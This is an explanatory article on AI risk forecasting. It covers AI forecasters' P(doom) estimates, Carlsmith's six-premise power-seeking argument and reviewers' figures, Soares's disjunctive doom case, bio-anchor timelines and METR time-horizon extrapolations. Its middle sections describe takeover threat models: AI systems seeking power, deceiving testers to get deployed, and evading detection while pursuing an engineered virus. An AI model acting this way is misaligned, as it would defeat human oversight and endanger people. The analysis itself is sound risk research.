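If treated as one forecaster's beliefs, the medians imply a yearly risk from AI of about 0.14% in the late 2020s, 0.29% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.14% after 2050. The AI forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are more than double the 2% and 5% that LEAP's experts gave.

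For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore average 6%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. This puts three models fairly close together, with Opus 5 well below them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI made two of the three, and Anthropic made the third as well as Opus 5. Models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, and so may share mistakes.

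AIRO also tests how the forecast risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest ECI score that any AI will have six months later, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming a score higher or lower than expected. At launch, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed the score it estimated had a 25% chance of being exceeded (its 75th percentile), its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would raise a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%, a large increase for a somewhat better benchmark score over six months. Faster progress may not cause the extra risk, though. Fierce competition between companies, for instance, could both speed up progress and make the companies careless.

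### Does parity carry over to rare, distant risks?

The institute cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to take AIRO seriously. The result offers some support, since a system that failed at ordinary questions would not be worth consulting about extinction. However, the systems that matched superforecasters were specialised. AIRO uses general models with research tools, and Alexander wrote in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

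Narayanan and Kapoor's point that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating rare risks also applies to ForecastBench. If an AI forecaster with a score of 68.8 gave 6% to events whose true probability was 0.6%, and such events made up one question in a hundred, the tenfold exaggeration would lower its score by only about 0.005 points. AIRO's own short-range forecasts won't soon show whether it exaggerates such risks either. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who had put the risk at 0.01% would have given the actual outcome a probability only 1% higher than a forecaster who had put it at 1%.

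De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI forecasters' main advantage is that they can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, where a person would have to rely on judgement. This advantage is smallest for events that have no precedent. He also reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or give too much weight to their own reasoning. These errors could matter more in a forecast that depends on a long argument.

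Alexander, who talked to staff of the institute, lists three abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated:

- **Conditional forecasts.** About a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.
- **Causal forecasts.** An AI system could estimate hundreds of combinations of circumstances and change one at a time, which would be tedious for people. To test this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, alter a single thing and watch what follows.
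- **Forecasts of AI progress.** In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts doubt that such misses amount to a special weakness.

AIRO's forecasts about faster progress require the model to predict AI progress, answer a conditional question and, if a government is to use the result, get the causes right. AIRO's basic forecast for 2050 also depends on how capable AI will be by then. If AI forecasters tend to underestimate progress, that could make AIRO's risk figures too low, even if the models exaggerate the danger of any given level of ability.

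### Are the models repeating human estimates?

AIRO's models can find published forecasts in their searches, and many of those forecasts were probably in their training data. The models' estimates closely resemble those of the AI experts in the institute's 2022 tournament. For an AI catastrophe defined in nearly the same way, the experts gave probabilities of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while the models gave 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts gave 20% and the models 19%. The superforecasters in the same tournament gave far lower figures.

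The resemblance could be a coincidence, or similar arguments could have led the models to similar estimates. If the models were copying, the newer LEAP forecasts would have been an obvious source, but only Opus 5 came close to LEAP's forecasts for 2050. Still, four matches are enough to make copying a serious possibility. It may be sensible for a model to draw on every published estimate and answer near the middle. But its answer would then be a summary of human opinion, and averaging it with the expert surveys would count the same opinions twice.

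The institute could investigate this by checking which sources the models list, then repeating the forecasts with those websites blocked. Blocking would not remove what the models had learned in training, so a better test would use comparable risks with no published estimates. A jump in AIRO's forecasts in the week after a new expert survey appeared would also suggest that the models were relying on published estimates, if nothing else had changed.

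## Estimates of doom built from a chain of premises

Most of the forecasters in the surveys, panels and dashboards gave a probability for the catastrophe as a whole. A forecaster can also calculate a P(doom) by listing the steps that would lead to catastrophe, estimating the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. For three steps, A, B and C:

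P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation is always true, and two people who disagree about the total can use it to find the step they disagree on. The hard parts are choosing the steps and estimating the probability of each one given the steps before it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered only the danger that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it, and excluded harm done by people using AI. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to seek it.

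His argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
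| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

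Carlsmith based his estimate for premise 1 on other research into AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own. For premise 2, he expected many valuable tasks to need planning, but gave a 20% chance that collections of narrow systems would do the work instead.

He found premise 3 hard to judge. Developers select AI systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so a system that is safe in every situation would be very hard to build. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it meets, and developers can restrict and monitor it. An unsafe system must also look good enough to deploy, which means that it deceives its testers or that its developers misjudge the risk or accept it under competitive pressure.

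Premise 4 gets a higher figure because it assumes that unsafe systems are easier to build and tempting to use. With many developers, somebody will probably use one. The remaining 35% is there because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far from the defeat of all humanity. For premise 5, Carlsmith therefore gave people a 60% chance of containing the problem. He had thought least about premise 6, which would be false if the AI systems created a good future.

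The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes that skip a premise. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity even without a strong incentive.

### Sensitivity and the later revision

Modest changes to two premises can change the product a lot. If premises 3 and 5 each rise from 40% to 55%, the product is 9.7%, and if they each fall to 25%, it is 2.0%. The same change in percentage points has a larger effect on a lower figure, because the product changes in proportion to each premise. Taking ten points off premise 5 cuts the product by a quarter, while taking ten points off premise 6 cuts it by about a tenth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

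In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. The best clue to his reasons is in his replies to a review by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably do far worse, and Carlsmith answered that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 for that reason. He would have had to raise premise 5 from 40% to about 78% to reach 10% through that premise alone, so he probably changed others too.

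A careful estimate can still double within 13 months. In a later essay, Carlsmith explains that nobody should think their probability is more than 50% likely to double. Someone who is 60% sure that their estimate will rise from 5% to 10% should already be at 6% or more. One doubling is therefore compatible with consistent beliefs, but a forecaster whose estimate keeps rising should ask why they didn't anticipate it.

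A reader who now considers premise 1 certain and accepts the other five figures would get 7.9%.

### What the reviewers estimated

Twelve reviewers of the report allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their estimates. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, the highest was more than 77%, from Soares, and the median was about 3%. The company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters how likely the same premises were, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their final medians. The table shows these medians alongside some of the individual reviewers' estimates, all in per cent.

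| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
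| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |

The reviewers differed most on premise 3 (0.1% to 90%) and premise 5 (below 1% to 95%). Thorstad's answers to both were the lowest or close to it. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that people could permanently lose power.

Large disagreements about the total don't require a large disagreement anywhere in particular. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel never differ by more than a factor of five on a premise, yet their products are about 44% and 0.4%, more than a hundredfold apart. (Kokotajlo's overall figure is higher than his product because he thinks multiplication gives answers that are too low.)

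Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimate 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070 or that safe ones would be much harder to build, but thought great damage almost certain if both happened. The engineer thought both were likely but gave great damage only a 10% chance if they happened. If APS systems appeared tomorrow and neither changed any other answer, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

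The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 10% chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage, not far below his 13.5%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what would happen after that. He gave a 38% chance that such damage would end in existential catastrophe, while their medians imply 2%. Part of this gap is ethical, because premise 6 concerns how bad a world run by AI would be, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters about that. He lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much and their track records mostly concern shorter-range questions.

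Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, though he later thought the figure should be closer to 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The agreement between the two men's estimates offers limited reassurance because both used the same six steps, and the number of steps may itself affect the answer.

### Does multiplication make the answer too low?

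Soares's main objection in his review is that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50%. With n steps, the product then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a result of this habit, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. That is almost the same as the long version's result, but it is a weak check because he chose the figures to be consistent with each other.

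Other people's answers suggest the bias is real, though its size varies. Soares got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise one. Garfinkel wrote in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his 0.4% surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the total they gave when asked for it directly. However, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

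Correlation between the steps is one likely cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly. Four safeguards each fail 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so each has a 50% chance of failing overall. Multiplying the four 50% chances together gives 6.25%, but the true chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%.

The chain rule also gives 21% if the forecaster updates at each step. Once one safeguard has failed, the world is probably handling AI badly, so the next has a 68% chance of failing, and the two after that have chances of 76% and 79%. But few people can imagine four disasters in a row and work out what they would then believe. Carlsmith agreed that hidden common causes deserved more thought, and suggested very fast AI progress and general incompetence as candidates. But he doubted that everything was connected.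 How hard alignment is, for example, has little to do with how soon AI arrives.

The product is also too low because it leaves out routes that violate one of Carlsmith's premises. If those routes carried as much risk as the ones that satisfy all six, the total would be about 10%. He thought they carried much less, because almost any AI takeover scenario includes capable systems, great damage and a final loss of control.

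His broader reply was that some claims really do need many things to be true, and that forecasters should multiply the probabilities in those cases, as they would to find the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning. They should include every step the argument needs and no others. In his view, even the shortest case for doom needs AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem and people to fail to solve it, and reasonable people can doubt each of these separately.

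Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, accounts for uncertainty about the probability of each step and reaches a lower best estimate of 1.6%. Suppose a chain has two steps, and the forecaster thinks each step's true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Each step averages 50%, so the product is 25%. But in three of the four combinations, at least one step has a 1% chance, which puts the total risk below 1%. Bates similarly concludes that the true risk is more likely than not under 3%. In this example, the average of 25% is still the right number for a decision that cannot wait.

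### Steps that a vivid story hides

A forecaster who lists too few steps can make the opposite mistake and set the probability too high. For an AI to kill everyone with an engineered virus, it would have to pursue that goal, get access to a laboratory, design a virus that works with little testing, avoid detection until it is too late, and reach people in remote places. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the scenario has about a 33% chance. Someone who pictures only the ending may assign a much higher probability, because details make a scenario easier to imagine even though each one can only lower its probability.

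Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting its conclusion directly, can hide steps in this way. He had the same doubt about his own scenario, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". In his experience, such visions of the future are usually wrong.

The standard answer is that AI could cause a catastrophe without following any particular sequence of events. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues this way for the claim that AGI could quickly outperform people. It lists many advantages AGI could have, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that several of them would be enough alone. Similarly, an AI with three independent plans, each 33% likely to work, would have about a 70% chance of succeeding with at least one. But real plans share steps. If all three depended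 on avoiding detection, one good monitoring system could stop them all, so having three plans would help the AI much less.

### When catastrophe is the default

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks only a narrow range of possible futures lead to survival.

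Soares lists many things that must go right. A leading developer needs a plan for using AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, and enough of a lead to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a real AGI to study. The developer must tell true solutions from false ones under great pressure, and must not let the technology leak. Soares accepts that some of these can compensate for others, since a very good technical solution would make coordination less important.

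The choice of default can outweigh every other judgement. In this table, a forecaster gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

| Number of steps | P(doom) if catastrophe requires them all | P(doom) if survival requires them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Soares gave his own example in the review. Suppose survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse these numbers, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's.

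Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't require all three. People might solve an easy problem in ten years, or solve it with a mediocre research culture. If they had even a 25% chance of surviving when at least one of the three was missing, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 42%.

A forecaster can check the two lists against each other, because the probabilities of doom and survival must add up to 100%. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of doom from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other has 72.5% unaccounted for. At least one list must then have steps that aren't necessary or figures that are too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a simpler version of this check by restating Carlsmith's 5% as 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which the commenter thought was a lot.

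Lifland raised a related problem in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's framing, which asks how humanity could avoid catastrophe up to a deadline, led people to underestimate the risk. Avoiding one disaster leaves the danger in place if many other developers can build the same kind of system, so he would instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

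The problems on Soares's list are also correlated. A society that can solve one can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each one. Soares concedes this, and says that adding more hurdles cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He remains pessimistic because of events such as the US government's early ban on private COVID-19 testing.

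Part of the argument over defaults therefore depends on whether people would respond well to a serious AI accident, and past disasters offer some evidence. Soares thinks they would not, and notes that even a pandemic did not end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which some countries cut back sharply on nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agrees that such a shock might be enough, but he doubts it will come, because the AI would have to be capable of killing millions of people but not everyone.

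Treating doom as the default outcome can also leave a premise unstated. In a comment on Soares's post, titotal objected that the post treats a rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without listing this as an assumption. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human brains never evolved to do science and are probably easy to beat at it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for about 72 hours and surpassed the skill humans had built up over 2,500 years. This example shows how fast a machine can surpass people when it knows all the rules and can practise without limit, but an AI trying to overpower people who resist would have neither advantage.

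### The Doom Train

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the "Doom Train", a chain devised by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Each of its 11 stops is a reason to expect no catastrophe, and someone who rejects all 11 is left expecting doom. The stops include "AGI isn't coming soon", "Intelligence yields moral goodness" and "Superalignment is a tractable problem" (superalignment means aligning AI far more capable than people).

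The post gives a probability to each stop and arrives at 42.2%, so a long chain doesn't have to produce a tiny number. Eleven stops at 50% each would give about 0.05%. The estimate is much higher because the post dismisses several stops as implausible, including the claims that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence and that it won't be a physical threat.

The author became more optimistic about one stop, now giving a 30% chance that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it, because recent incidents had alarmed companies and officials without causing a catastrophe. That suggested danger would grow gradually. This is some evidence against Soares's view of warnings, but incidents involving today's models can't show whether later systems' failures will also be survivable.

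The headline figure depends heavily on the adjustments the author made after multiplying the probabilities. A year earlier, the chain had given 37.5%, and the author cut this to 3.38% by multiplying it by "Bayes factors" for considerations such as the superforecasters' low estimates. The factors' combined value was about 0.09. Bayes factors should multiply the odds, not the probability, which would have given 5.1%.

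In 2026 the author instead took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% on the chain:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Applying the same average to the previous year's 37.5% would have given 15.5%, so about 12 of the 14 points by which the author's P(doom) rose came from the new method, as the author largely acknowledges. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The author calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and mentions a logarithmic average as an alternative. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%.

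## Arrival dates computed from trends and models

Carlsmith's first premise depends on a timeline. Forecasters can ask experts for an arrival date or calculate one. To calculate it, they measure something that has grown steadily, decide what level of it AGI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that level.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became the best-known calculation of this kind. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra used biological evidence, mainly from the human brain, to estimate how much computation such a system would need.

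Cotra began by estimating the computation needed to train the system, basing each estimate on a biological quantity, or anchor. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so one anchor is the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs by that age. The largest anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which assume a neural network comparable to the brain, trained with known methods. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

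Next, she projected the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year. Its size depends on how much money a developer will spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use them. Finally, for each year, she added up the probabilities of the requirements that such a run would meet. The median date is the year this total passes 50%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest affordable run is 10²⁶ operations and the requirement is 10³⁰. If spending grows by 40% a year, operations per dollar by 30% and algorithmic efficiency by 40%, the affordable run grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.5, each year and reaches the requirement in about ten years. A requirement 1,000 times as large would add only about seven years, so a rough estimate of the brain's computation is good enough for many purposes. But Cotra's lowest and highest anchors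 differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is more than 40 years of growth at this rate. The arrival date therefore depends heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which Cotra had to choose by judgement.

The growth rates matter as much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year instead of growing by 40%, the ten years would shrink to about five and a half.

AI Prophecy Index, an online collection of forecasts, lists Cotra's original median as about 2052 and her revised one as about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra moved her estimate earlier partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and partly because she had come to think that developers might be able to train the system on short tasks, which takes less computation. She also adopted a less demanding definition of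 "transformative", so the two medians refer to slightly different events.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the Bio Anchors report correctly predicted the AI boom and the benefits of ever larger models, and was usually right where its critics disagreed. But it also says that an arrival date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

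### Extrapolating time horizons

The evaluation group METR tracks what AI can do instead of the computation behind it. Its main measure is the time horizon, the time skilled people need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People with relevant skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

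In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the extrapolation is:

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

time needed = 2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months

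That gives September 2027. If each doubling takes seven months, as METR first estimated, the same 2.6 doublings take about 18 months and the date is mid-2028. The gap between the two dates grows with the number of doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which takes 22 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one.

Which rate to use depends on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, they can no longer increase that share so quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, equals tenfold growth per year, so it shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

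### What a month-long horizon would leave out

A 50% success rate would be too low for a worker to keep a job for long. If a model's odds of success rise by a factor of 1.8 each time a task's length halves, a model that succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours and 98% of those that take about 16 minutes. Going from 50% to 80% success on month-long tasks would take another 2.4 doublings, or eight to nine months at the fast rate.

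In a note on the method's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original METR paper's main authors makes a similar point. Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but existing tests can't measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

The 50% horizons are imprecise too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Long tasks are the hardest to measure because having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

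These errors affect the growth rate less than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, such an error would shift an arrival date by only about four months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would be faster than it appears.

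The choice of tasks could matter more. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, and a computer can check the answers. AI companies train their models on the same kind of work. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The note by METR's author reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen. It also puts one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

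Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks especially easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from an AI company's work. If these other horizons grow just as quickly, a horizon three times shorter would delay a milestone by about six months at the fast rate, and one 100 times shorter would delay it by two years.

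METR's November update also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for timelines because AI research depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

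Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) argues that benchmarks are far more misleading than this. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the companies. From benchmark scores, he estimates that the best AI in September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The horizon was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

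Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, whereas the 27 hours METR measured is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon were about 5 hours, as in the earlier example, it would be 26 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments are impossible. If more than a fifth of them fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, no task length gives 80% success and the measured horizon falls to zero, however capable the AI is. Even so, the companies' data are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a month-long horizon on benchmarks could take over a month of someone's work.

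Replacing a worker also takes more than completing long tasks. People on a months-long project consult colleagues and respond to a manager's feedback, which METR's original tasks did not involve. A METR author adds that doubling the horizon may not double the amount of work that gets automated, because AI may fail in more complicated ways on longer tasks and need more human help each time.

But AI might also become able to do long projects quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that people can divide most year-long software projects into tasks of a few weeks or less. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If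 it did work, AI would progress from month-long projects to multi-year ones much faster than the doubling trend suggests.

### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

A simple extrapolation assumes that AI progress will continue at its recent pace even as AI takes over more of the research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to calculate how much this would speed things up. Its forecasts cover TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, and two others that should come before it:

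- **Automated Coder (AC):** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The model's inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, how much AI already speeds up coding, how fast that help is increasing, and how good AI is at choosing experiments ("research taste"). A simulation then runs through a loop:

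1. More capable AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments.
2. This extra research labour, combined with computing power for experiments, produces better algorithms.
3. Better algorithms let the company get more from each training run.
4. The company trains a more capable AI, which contributes still more labour.

The loop accelerates if each improvement in AI increases research effort by more than the difficulty of the next improvement rises. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort available, while the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much effort. The next doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80%, of the time. If the first takes six months and the pattern continues, any number of doublings fits into 30 months. But suppose computing power stays fixed, and doubling the labour increases effective research effort by only 30% because researchers have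 to wait for experiments. Each doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

### Criticism of the 2025 version

The 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* extrapolated time horizons to a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than AC. It gave a large share of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the previous one. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that this curve had little justification and fitted past data badly, and that the starting horizon hardly affected the result.

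The last problem is that the curve reaches any horizon within a fixed time, whether it starts at an hour or a second. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The main argument given for such a curve is that an AGI could complete tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than an exponential. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show when, or that 10% is the right figure.

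The forecast's contributors also disagreed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the 2025 timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to its article preserved on Longterm Wiki. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, had a median of 2030 rather than the model's December 2028 because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

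In December 2025 the group introduced the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole research loop. At first it still used time horizons to date AC, which required a guess about how the doubling time would change. Suppose AC is ten doublings away and the first takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, AC arrives in 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives in 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, in 64. According to METR's note, changing this one parameter could move the model's date for AC from 2028 to 2050.

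In August 2026 the group added two alternatives to time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue. It also accounted for the time needed to retrain a model with new algorithms, which made an extremely rapid takeoff less likely. Sarma and colleagues would also like independent institutions to test such models, because influential forecasts in this field have had little outside validation.

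### How the authors' dates moved in 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Median of late 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | AC | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027, according to all the authors |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

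AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. New measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's change brings a date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement could show which figure is correct. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward another six months.

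The August version allows a simpler calculation. Let U be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecaster assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time of (U − 1) × log₂[(U at AC − 1) ÷ (U now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The result is 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Each row below changes one of his estimates:

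| Change | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

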